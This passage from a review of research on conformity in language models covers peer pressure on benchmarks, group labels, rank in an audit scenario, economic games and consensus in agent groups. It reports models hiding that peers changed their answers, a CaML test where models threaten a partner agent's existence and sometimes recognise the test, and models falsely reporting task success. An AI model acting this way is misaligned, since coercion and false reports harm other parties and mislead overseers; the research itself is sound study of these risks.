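| Four wrong answers, each with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Going from one wrong peer to four doubled the rate on MMLU and raised it by half or more on the other sets. When models abandoned an MMLU answer, they switched to the peers' option 83.6% of the time, and the figures for GPQA and SimpleQA were slightly higher. Confusion from the extra text does not fully explain this, because MMLU questions have three wrong options and random changes would have landed on the peers' option about a third of the time.

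Models differ greatly around these averages. When four peers gave a wrong answer on MMLU questions that the model had got right, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat adopted it 1.8% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat 83.7% of the time. A model that keeps its answers on one test may still change them on another. The same Yi model gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA.

The same models also followed groups that were right. When four peers named the correct answer, the models corrected 59.6% of their mistakes on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA. Their resistance to wrong groups fell in the same order, which is roughly what good judgement would produce. Working alone, the models answered only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and someone with that record would usually do well to accept an answer that four others agree on. The drawback is that the models can also give up the few answers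 they had right when the group is wrong.

It is less clear that the models respond to the number of peers itself, because four peers also repeat the answer four times. Hu and Qu separated the two effects with a control that had no speakers. In six small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer overturned 66.5% of correct answers, compared with 10.3% after a plain re-ask. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4%. Rewording each line made almost no difference (65.9%), but naming an option that did not exist lowered the rate to 15.2%. Repeating a plausible answer was therefore enough to sway these models, even without speakers. Hussain and Nielbo had no such control, so part of the increase they found from one peer to four may come from repetition.

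### Dissenters, reasons and certainty

Models conform less to wrong peers when one peer gives the correct answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, replacing one of four wrong peers with a correct one lowered conformity by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. This replacement removes a wrong peer, breaks the unanimity and shows the model the right answer, all at once. Another condition separates out the effect of the right answer by having the fourth peer disagree with the other three but give a different wrong answer. Resistance on MMLU then rose by only 1.5 points, within the margin of error, and 14 of the 23 models became less resistant. Evidently, the dissenter's correct answer was what helped. Hussain and Nielbo point to a similar result in people from 1969, when Vernon Allen and John Levine found that a partner who gave the subject's own answer reduced conformity on every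 type of question, while a more extreme dissenter reduced it only on some.

In an apparent exception from BenchForm, Qwen2 72B's error rate rose from about 30% to 39.9% when one of the six peers in the Trust version dissented. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can make conformity worse. But this dissenter had answered all the earlier questions wrongly while the other five answered correctly, so its support may have counted against the right option. Soffer and colleagues found that a dissenter's group label can matter too.

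The wording of the peers' replies had smaller effects. "I am absolutely certain the answer is A" persuaded less than a plain statement on all three question sets, and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Giving a reason persuaded slightly more, by 2.1 points on MMLU and almost nothing on GPQA. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a reason as evidence and claimed certainty as a reason for suspicion. But the peers gave the same reason for every question, that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which contains no evidence. Each condition also used only one wording, so the result for certainty could be due to that particular phrase. The swapped explanations of Laustsen and colleagues are better evidence that content matters, because they were about the text in question.

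### Social impact theory

Social psychologists have a general account of such effects. In social impact theory, which Bibb Latané developed, pressure on a person depends on three properties of its sources: how many there are ($N$), how strong they are ($S$), for instance in authority or expertise, and how close they are ($I$, for immediacy) in space, time or social ties:

$$\text{conformity} = f(N, S, I)$$

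The formula lists what matters without fixing the shape of $f$. The theory predicts more conformity when any of the three increases.

Bellina and colleagues tested these predictions on 12 open models with 3 to 34 billion weights, using their version of Asch's line task and two similar tasks that required matching a colour or a number of dots. They listed up to ten wrong replies after the question and recorded the probability of a wrong answer.

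Group size had a strong effect on conformity. Asch's students conformed almost as much with three opponents as with more, but most of the models kept conforming more as the group grew, and some ended up agreeing with it almost every time. Only a few of the larger models levelled off at three or four opponents. Qwen2.5 32B's conformity varied with group size in nearly the same way for lines, colours and dots. It fell sharply when a fifth of the replies were correct, and almost disappeared when half were.

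Strength and closeness also had the predicted effects. Replies from "scientists" or "judges" had more effect than those from "kids" or "chatbots", and models followed members of their own assigned group more than outsiders. To vary closeness in space and time, the researchers added notes such as "10 meters away" or "10 minutes ago" to each reply. Conformity fell by up to about 30% when the notes described the sources as distant. Most models also conformed more when told that others would see their answer, which matches the fruit vote of Bito and colleagues.

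A note about distance has no bearing on which line is longer, so these results are hard to explain as sensible use of evidence. They may come from patterns in human writing, in which people give more weight to those near them. Bellina and colleagues do not commit to an explanation. The results also match the theory only in the direction of the effects, and for group size most of the models depart from the human curve. The study had not yet passed peer review in August 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026).

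### What a model reports after switching

Models often don't disclose that their peers changed their answer. Weng and colleagues asked two models about 514 cases in which they had conformed to the group. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260. Hu and Qu found that their models' explanations rarely mentioned the inserted answers. Those models were also usually confident in the new, wrong answer, so low confidence would not have revealed the switch.

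*Silent Dissent* (2026) instead measures how strongly a model's internal activity still represents the premise behind its original answer. It divides the result for agents that gave in by the result for agents whose peers had agreed with them. A ratio near 1 would mean that giving in had left the premise intact. The ratio was 0.06 for a Llama model that gave in 90% of the time and 1.35 for Qwen3.5-4B, which gave in 8% of the time. Two other models gave in 25% and 39% of the time and had ratios of 0.35 and 0.45, so the ratio did not fall steadily as models gave in more often. The researchers present this as an observation and not a finding, because the ratio compares different sets of questions. In two of the four models, mentioning a rival premise weakened the original about as much as giving in did.

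### Consistency and accuracy

Laustsen and colleagues found that models that labelled texts more consistently when alone also tended to be easier to sway, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The correlation is based on only twelve points, from four models on three tasks, so its size is uncertain. Gemma 27B is the clearest case. It gave about 98% of the sarcasm texts the same label in all ten runs, but had an average influence score of 0.89 on that task. Hussain and Nielbo, on the other hand, report that models with higher solo accuracy tended to conform less, with a correlation of −0.64 across 23 models on MMLU.

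These results are compatible, because a model can be consistent without knowing the answer. In the sarcasm data, each label is correct for about half of the texts. Gemma 27B gave one particular label to 92% of the texts in all ten runs, so it must have been wrong every time on more than a third of them. Its consistency came largely from favoring that label, and such a preference gives a model no argument to weigh against a peer's explanation.

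Accuracy is a better sign that the model has some way of working out or checking the answer. Hussain and Nielbo's most striking evidence for this is a correlation of −0.92 between conformity and accuracy across the 57 MMLU subjects, with all the models' results averaged within each subject. On SimpleQA, models gave up 77.5% of correct answers that were numbers and 59.8% of those that were people's names. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its conformity was weak on that benchmark (−0.17), which makes sense if resistance depends on checking, because knowing many facts does not help a model verify one particular date.

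Guessing could produce a similar pattern. A larger share of a weak model's correct answers are lucky guesses, which it has no reason to defend. If a model answers a share $k$ of four-option questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. The average accuracy of 36.9% on GPQA then implies that $k$ is about 16% and that lucky guesses make up 57% of the correct answers, compared with about 12% on MMLU.

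Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, and more accurate models still conformed less. This filter probably removes many guesses, but it also selects answers on which the model had already resisted a peer. A related problem is that a low conformity rate is weak evidence of resistance when the model can hardly do the task. Soffer and colleagues deal with this by labelling each result with the share of questions the model could solve alone.

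Bellina and colleagues conclude from the visual tests that better performance does not protect a model from conformity, but this does not contradict the link with accuracy. They used only images that the model always got right, so accuracy could not vary. They measured performance as the raw score that the model assigns to the correct option, which is closer to confidence. That score did not predict conformity, but the difficulty of the image did. The closer the two colours were, the more often Qwen2.5 32B followed the group, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between difficulty and conformity. A model that answers correctly every time can therefore still be near the limit of what it can tell apart, where a group easily changes its answer.

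The mixed findings on model size fit the same explanation, since size seems to help only where it makes the model better at the task. Weng and colleagues found in BenchForm that the share of correct solo answers that survived both the Trust and Doubt versions rose from 19.6% in Qwen2 7B to 57.6% in Qwen2 72B. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and the number of weights a model uses at a time. Among Hu and Qu's three Qwen models, the larger ones were more susceptible. Bellina and colleagues found that larger models conformed less on easy images but not on images at the edge of their ability.

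No study here measured consistency and accuracy together on the same models, so this account still needs a direct test. Accuracy, with a correlation of −0.64, accounts for only about 40% of the variation between models, and the rest has no agreed explanation. The more accurate models were also somewhat slower to accept a correct answer from their peers on MMLU. Prompts designed to reduce conformity involve the same trade-off, which a later section discusses.

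### Old, small and current models

Most of these numbers come from models that were small or are now old. BenchForm's most capable models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024. Hu and Qu tested no model with more than 9 billion weights, and Bellina and colleagues tested none with more than 34 billion. Laustsen and colleagues ran compressed copies of their models, which may behave differently from the originals.

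A few of the models Hussain and Nielbo tested were from 2026, and these were comparatively resistant on MMLU. Four wrong peers overturned 3.4% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's correct answers and 9.2% of Gemma 4 26B's. On SimpleQA, they overturned 43.8% and 68.3%, respectively. The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the results may not apply to models that use them.

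The evidence on current frontier models comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. The models filled the gap in ten English sentences, one of which asks for an adjective to describe the destruction of a rainforest. The researchers first had each model complete every sentence 100 times to find which words it favoured. The model then chose among four options, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked a word it chose less often itself.

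All six models moved toward the group. When the group picked another word that the model often wrote unprompted, one participant raised that word's share by an average of 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, with increases for ten ranging from 33 points for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the group picked a word the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to the model's favourite, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. When the meaning was largely different, the average change was zero, and no model moved by more than 2 points. On average, groups of ten had hardly more effect than groups of five.

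Several words can fit such a gap equally well, so a model that switches from one good word to another has not necessarily made a mistake. The result for distant words suggests that a group cannot easily push these models into an answer they can identify as wrong, at least in a task this similar to their training. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few peers could still move a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this. They also did not use questions with a single correct answer that is hard to check, such as the dates and numbers in SimpleQA, where the open-weight models changed their answers most often.

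## How a partner's stated identity or rank changes behaviour

Most experiments on identity and rank keep what the partner says or does the same and change only the label the prompt gives the partner. For example, Bellina and colleagues attributed the same wrong answers to "scientists" or to "kids".

Changing only a partner's label is easy with scripted peers, but a live partner's messages vary from one conversation to the next. To limit this problem, *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners* used the same model behind both labels. In 2,000 simulated conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo talked to a partner that the researchers labelled as human or as AI. It asked "human" partners more questions, was more polite to them and referred more often to mental states. With "AI" partners, it wrote more words and used a more positive tone. In a companion study, people talked to partners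 with the same labels. Only the use of the filler word "like" changed in a similar way in both studies.

One experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied the partner's stated name and its real model independently. A Claude Opus model could give money to a recipient that was either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the prompt identified the recipient by one of those names, true or false. Recipients named as Claude Opus 4.8 received money in 55.0% of sessions, compared with 20.6% for those named as GPT-5.5. The recipient's real model made almost no difference (36.9% for Opus and 38.8% for GPT-5.5). Since the giver was also an Opus model, it may have been favouring its own kind or just that name.

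### Wrong answers from insiders and outsiders

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine multiple-choice tasks, including school science, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's line test drawn in text characters. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. Seven scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer without a reason. One sentence in the instructions assigned the model to a group, and each participant's answer carried a group label, as in "Participant 1 (AI assistant): C".

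The researchers divided the participants in three ways. The first was an arbitrary split into Blue and Green groups. It copies the psychologist Henri Tajfel's "minimal group" experiments, in which people favoured their own group even when the division meant nothing. The second separated AI assistants from humans, and the third separated the target's own model family from GPT models. When nobody had a label, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

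| Division | Seven wrong insiders | Seven wrong outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from the subject's own group and fell to 8% when it came from another group. The models' average increase for insiders is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 6.3 percentage points before correction for the number of comparisons. The difference between insiders and outsiders is much better established, averaging 9.1 points (interval 6.7 to 11.5) and appearing in all three divisions. Swapping the two colours made almost no difference, so the models were not simply favouring the word "Blue".

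Human outsiders were an exception, because the models followed them about as often as they followed unlabelled participants. The trained deference to human input mentioned earlier may offset the models' usual tendency to follow outsiders less. Soffer and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation: a model may already assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human. In that case the baseline is itself a human majority, and the lack of a difference is weak evidence of how models treat people. Whichever explanation is right, the models followed seven wrong AI assistants 5.6 points more often than seven wrong humans.

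### A correct ally from the other group

In a further test, one of the seven participants gave the correct answer. Asch's students made far fewer errors when they had an ally like this. For the models, an ally's effect depended on which groups the ally and the majority belonged to.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally is an insider | Ally is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
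| Outsiders | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally who gave the right answer made no reliable difference when it came from the same group as the majority. An insider who contradicted six outsiders helped a little. But when an outsider gave the right answer against six insiders, the models adopted the wrong answer more often than if nobody had objected. Giving outsiders' answers less weight would make the correct answer less helpful but not harmful, so it doesn't easily explain this result. The lone outsider seems to have made the insiders' agreement more persuasive.

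Soffer and colleagues warn about a human reviewer who objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved, in a system where another agent decides which comments to act on. Their evidence is weaker for this case than for colours or model families. A correct human raised conformity to a wrong AI majority from 17.4% to 20.0%, and the confidence interval for the increase nearly reaches zero. Conformity rose from 16.4% to 22.5% with colours and from 16.4% to 21.6% with model families.

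An unlabelled dissenter clearly helped in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, but group labels are not the only reason for the difference. When Soffer and colleagues removed the labels, one correct ally still barely changed average conformity (14.1%, compared with 13.3%). Their ally faced six opponents, while Hussain and Nielbo's faced three. The models Soffer and colleagues tested were also smaller on average, and the ally's effect varied with model size. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with one ally, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Most of the smaller models gave up the wrong answer only when the correct answers approached a majority.

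All these models had to answer with a single letter. When the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning first, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%. Wrong insiders now had a success rate of 8.1% and wrong outsiders 5.6%, so the gap between the groups shrank to 2.4 points but remained statistically significant. An outside ally no longer made matters worse on average, and a correct human now slightly reduced conformity to a wrong AI majority. (A later section weighs reasoning as a general defence.)

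### Playing against "yourself"

In these tests, the label affects which answer a model accepts. Economic games show whether it also affects how generously a model treats a partner. In a public goods game, each player receives some points and secretly decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and the players share it equally. In the version that Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used with pairs of models, each player received 10 points per round and the pool grew by a factor of 1.6. A player who contributed $c_1$ while the other contributed $c_2$ therefore ended the round with

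$$(10 - c_1) + \frac{1.6\,(c_1 + c_2)}{2}$$

Each player ends with 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if both contribute nothing. If one contributes 10 and the other nothing, the contributor ends with 8 and the other player with 18. Each point contributed returns only 0.8 points to the player who gave it, so a player who cares only about its own score in that round should keep everything, even though both do better if both contribute than if neither does.

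Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B, in games of 20 rounds. They told each model that it was facing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was facing itself. They also told it to pursue the common good or to maximise its own points, or gave it no goal. They ran 100 games for every combination, then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that dropped the reminder of the opponent's identity in every round and the requirement to give reasons for each choice.

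The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when it was told it was playing against itself, in games where both models had the same goal. The first number in each cell is from the original version and the second from the reworded one.

| Model | Common good | No goal given | Own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 / −0.47 | +0.51 / +0.30 | +2.98 / +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 / −0.26 | +0.47 / +0.18 | +3.25 / +0.53 |
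| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 / +0.35 | +0.19 / −0.17 | +1.96 / −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 / −0.08 | +0.11 / −0.40 | +2.64 / −0.63 |

In the original version, models with a selfish goal clearly became more generous toward "themselves", while models with a cooperative goal became less generous. Long and Teplica consider the reworded version broadly consistent with this pattern, because five or six of the nine combinations of goals still gave significant differences. But the reported differences are much smaller than in the original version, and several changed sign. In a third study, four real copies of a model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with the cooperative goal gave up to about 2.5 points more when it knew that the others were copies, the opposite of what it had done in pairs. Naming the partner evidently has some effect, but the direction depends on the set-up.

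The reason is unclear. A selfish player that expects a copy to reason as it does has a good reason to contribute, because the copy will probably make the same choice. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that both players had similar abilities. But this explanation doesn't account for why cooperative models gave less. The experiment also had no condition that named a different model, so some of the effect may come from naming any specific model instead of saying "another AI agent". Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes took its own name to mean that it was playing a different AI.

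People may respond less to such labels. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed tokens to a group that included a bot, which the researchers labelled as human or AI. The label changed their contributions by less than 5% of what they had to spend, and they responded mainly to the group's behaviour. However, the participants saw only the group's combined results, and might respond more to a partner whose own choices they could see.

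### Learning what a label means

A model's response to a label must depend partly on what it has read about the group. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* by training separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each of four sets of about 12,000 documents they had generated. The documents, which included news articles, research papers and forum threads, were about people who use AI assistants. All four sets described the same tasks but gave the users different motives. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. The other two described users pursuing legitimate self-interest and users who just wanted to finish a task.

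The researchers measured the result with a trust game. The model starts with $10 and can send any whole number of dollars to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player decides how much of it to send back. If the model sends $4, the other player receives $12. If that player returns $5, the model ends with $11 and the other player with $7. The amount the model sends measures its trust, because it profits only if the other player returns more than it sent.

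The prompt described the other player as a person, a regular user of AI assistants or an AI agent, sometimes with a record of how they had treated earlier partners. When that record showed ten generous exchanges, the model trained on text about exploitative users sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to a regular user of AI assistants. The model trained on text about helpful users sent about $8.60 to both. A good record therefore did not remove the distrust of AI users that the first model had learned in training.

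That distrust also spread to groups that the documents did not describe. When given no record, the model trained on documents about exploitation expected less money back from people in general and from AI agents than the other model did, although the gap was largest for AI users. A separate simulation placed one such agent among four others that shared a limited resource. All 15 groups exhausted the resource within a simulated year, whereas 14 of 15 preserved it when that agent was replaced with one trained on documents about helpful users.

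After ten exchanges in which the other side had returned little, the model trained on exploitation sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. A simple forecast of the payoff does not explain the difference, because both records pointed to a poor return. The model may have treated the person's record as a sign of bad intentions and the device's as bad luck.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, and got similar results. The copy trained on exploitation again sent less to an unfamiliar person than the copy trained on helpfulness ($1.10 compared with $3.40). But it predicted that it would get slightly more money back, so a model's behaviour can differ from what its predictions would suggest.

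### Superiors, colleagues and clients

A partner's rank, like its group membership, can affect its influence. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) studied this in auditing, where researchers have long examined how people respond to pressure from superiors and clients. The target model played a senior associate at an audit firm who had to estimate a figure in a manufacturer's accounts, such as how much the company should set aside for unpaid bills. In one case the client had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million.

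After the model gave its estimate, a message said that someone considered it too high or too low. The message contained no new information and asked the model to reconsider. The objection came from the engagement partner (who leads the audit), a fellow senior associate, an outside associate reviewing the audit's quality, or the client's chief financial officer. A control message only asked the model to confirm or revise its assessment. The client's figure was always below the audit team's expectation, so "too high" pushed the model toward the client's position and "too low" pushed it away.

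Wang tested twelve settings, each a model at a particular level of reasoning. The table gives the share of trials in which the model changed its estimate, for seven of these settings. In each pair, the first number is for "too high" and the second for "too low".

| Model | Control | Partner | Colleague | Outside reviewer | Client's finance chief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 3% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
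| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 3% | 0% / 36% | 0% / 22% | 0% / 25% | 0% / 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | 0% | 17% / 94% | 0% / 36% | 0% / 31% | 0% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% / 44% | 14% / 33% | 6% / 17% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% / 100% | 6% / 0% | 14% / 8% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25% | 94% / 100% | 56% / 81% | 64% / 81% | 42% / 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 0% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 97% | 94% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

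The partner had the most influence in most of these settings, though the importance of rank varied. Sonnet 5.5 almost always deferred to the partner and hardly ever to a colleague, while Sol responded to the two much more similarly. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only toward the higher, more cautious figure, while the other models followed objections in either direction. Compared with the control, the partner's objections significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings, and the colleague's did so in seven. Correcting for multiple tests reduces the colleague's count to three, so the evidence for peer pressure is weaker.

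The client's finance chief had little success. GPT-6 never lowered its estimate at the client's request in any setting, and neither did Opus or Sonnet. Gemma with reasoning on was a partial exception. It always accepted the finance chief's suggestion that its estimate was too low, though that suggestion went against the client's interest.

An auditor's colleagues are insiders and the client is an outsider, so this could be another case of group favouritism. Wang tested that explanation by adding a reviewer from another firm who had nothing to gain. This reviewer did not have significantly less influence than the colleague in any setting, and had more in three. Wang concludes that the models were responding to the challenger's stake in the outcome, not to membership of the firm. However, the outside reviewer had the formal job of checking the audit, which may have added authority that the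 colleague lacked.

Some messages also hinted at personal gain. The partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion, or the finance chief mentioned that the company admired the model's work and would soon be recruiting. Models moved less toward the challenger's position after these hints than after a neutral remark of similar length. Opus described the job hint as a threat to its independence every time, but never described the promotion hint that way. The profession's ethics code makes a similar distinction, listing employment with a client as a threat. The praise in the hints may explain part of the reduction, since an earlier neutral remark that implied approval also made models yield less.

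The challengers in this experiment all had human jobs, and their objections reached the model in messages that a user would normally write. An AI reviewer with the title of partner might have less influence, or more. The cases also had no correct figure, so the results show whom the models followed but not whether they were wrong to do so.

### When the model is in charge

Rank can also change how a model treats a partner below it. CaML (Compassion in Machine Learning), a research group, tested this in 2026 with an office scenario. The target model needs a small piece of work, such as a tidied data file, from another agent called Atlas. Only Atlas can do the work, and it faces shutdown if it fails. Atlas politely declines every time. The target model can write to Atlas again, report the task as complete or, in most versions, report that it failed. It is not instructed to pressure Atlas. CaML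 placed the target model's messages on a nine-step scale of pressure, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

When the prompt described the target model as a coordinator of equal rank, the four models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. The two Claude models did so in 1 of 60, in a later repeat of the test. Atlas ran on a Claude model in nearly all the tests, so only the Claude models were interacting with a model from their own family, which complicates the comparison between developers.

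The effect of rank was clearest in versions that hid the pressure scale from the target model. The four non-Claude models made existential threats in 109 of 240 conversations as coordinators and 166 of 240 as managers. These threats increased in all ten office tasks and in each of these models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already made them in most conversations.

Some of the apparent effect of rank may have arisen because the word "manager" made the scenario look more like a test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only model with fully visible reasoning, recognised the scenario as a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and in 4 of 30 as a coordinator, and it tended to make its worst threats in the conversations where it recognised the test. However, its threats stayed near the maximum under the coordinator label, even though it noticed the test less often.

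Dishonesty depended less on rank. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely reported success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no way to report failure. When they could report failure, Grok never falsely reported success and Gemini did so once. CaML notes that this option did not reduce coercion.

### Information or group habit

A label can be useful evidence of how far to trust a source. A client's finance chief gains from a lower estimate, so a model can sensibly use that label to ignore the person's unsupported objection. The trust game also fits this reading, because one model learned a false picture of AI users from its training documents and acted on it.

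A colour label such as "Green" gives no information about whether a participant can answer a science question, yet wrong answers from Green outsiders lost more of their influence than wrong answers from any other outsiders. Soffer and colleagues think models most likely learned this habit from training text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. They suggest that such a habit may be easier to override than a human motive, which would fit the findings that the effects are smaller in models than in humans and weaken when models reason first.

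Another of their experiments helps separate the two explanations. They replaced the groups with safety credentials, describing peers as, for example, "safety-audited" or "unaudited". They also told the target model that it had the credential or that it lacked it, or left its status unstated. The table shows how often the target model adopted the wrong answer.

| The model's own standing | Majority with the credential | Majority without it |
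|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The peers' credential matters in every row, as expected if models treat it as a sign of reliability. But reliability cannot explain the differences between the rows. A model told that it lacked the credential followed only the uncredentialed majority more, which was now its own group, although it had less reason to rely on its own answers and so should have followed both majorities more. A model told that it had the credential followed the credentialed majority more often than when its own standing was unstated, although it had more reason to rely on its own answers. Reliability and group membership therefore both seem to play a part, and in this experiment the peers' credential had the larger effect.

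Treating a credential as information does not make its influence reasonable either, because a safety audit is weak evidence of scientific knowledge and the model cannot check that one took place. When the model and the wrong majority both had the credential, a single correct peer without it raised conformity to 35.8%, the highest rate in the study.

The balance may differ in newer models. In the audit experiment, an outsider with no stake had at least as much influence as a colleague, which suggests that group loyalty had little effect. An Opus model's preference for recipients named "Claude Opus 4.8" does suggest group loyalty, but it concerned who should receive money, not who was right. A more direct test would give the outsiders a better record of correct answers than the insiders. Research cited by Soffer and colleagues found that people discount outsiders' judgements even then. The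 models in BenchForm did respond to their peers' records, but those peers had no group labels, so models have not yet been tested on whether they favour group membership or past accuracy when the two conflict.

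## Consensus and collective bias in large groups of agents

In most experiments so far, one model reacted to peers whose answers stayed fixed. In a group of interacting agents, each new choice becomes part of what the next agent reads. A weak tendency to follow others can then grow until the whole group agrees, or it can fade. Researchers have used methods from statistical physics to work out which will happen, and some argue that a group can settle on a position its members would not choose alone.

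### Agents that see only each other's choices

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, removed nearly everything from the situation except the group's own opinions. (*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.) All the agents in a group run on the same model, and half of them start with each of two options, "k" and "z". The experiment then repeats three steps:

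1. A program picks one agent at random.
2. It gives the model a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each one supports.
3. The model replies with the option it wants to support, which becomes that agent's new entry in the list.

The agents keep no memory of earlier steps, and the list omits the chosen agent's own current option. Neither option is correct, and the result has no consequences. The options are meaningless letters because models favour some words regardless of what the group supports. With "yes" and "no", for example, they strongly preferred "yes". The program also swapped the two letters at random between steps so that any remaining preference for one letter would not consistently favour the same side.

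De Marzo and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents, with each agent choosing about ten times. Groups run on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while those run on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Groups run on Llama 3 70B moved clearly toward agreement but did not reach it in that time. In another simulation, they started with 150 Llama agents, and whenever a group failed to agree, they split it along its lines of disagreement. The splitting stopped once the groups were small enough to agree, and a group of 25 did so quickly.

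### The majority force

The researchers describe the state of a group by its lean:

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}$$

Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents supporting each option, and $N$ is the size of the group. A 30–20 split gives a lean of 0.2, an even split gives 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option closely followed one curve (GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception):

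$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that nearly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at −1 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive ones. The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the option most of its group holds. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. If the group is split 30–20, the agent has a 55% chance of joining the larger side when β is 0.5 and a 69% chance when β is 2.

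If all the agents choose again after reading the same list, their new lean will be $\tanh(\beta m)$ on average, which is roughly β times the old lean when that lean is small. A small majority therefore shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. The table shows a group that starts with a 30–20 split.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
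| β = 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Even with β = 2, the lean never quite reaches 1. It settles where another round would leave it unchanged, at the solution of

$$m^* = \tanh(\beta m^*)$$

For β = 2 this is about 0.96, which means that 49 out of 50 agents hold the majority opinion. For β = 1.5 it is 0.86, so about 7% of the group still dissents at any time. A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority but does not guarantee full consensus.

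A rough calculation shows what full consensus requires. In a unanimous group, an agent that chooses again defects with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, or about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents will then have about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any time, and this number is below one only if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by analyzing the random fluctuations more carefully. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time a group needs to agree grows only logarithmically with the group's size, but below it the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group will never agree completely.

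Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, the Curie–Weiss model, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. In that model, β is the inverse of temperature. Researchers can therefore reuse a well-understood theory, but the formula describes only how often an AI model follows the majority, not why.

### How large a group can agree

In most of these models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for consensus rose. The two meet at what De Marzo and colleagues call the critical group size, which was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the level needed for consensus with 1,000 agents, the largest group they studied. Difficulty counting long lists probably doesn't explain the decline in β, since the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks of different lengths.

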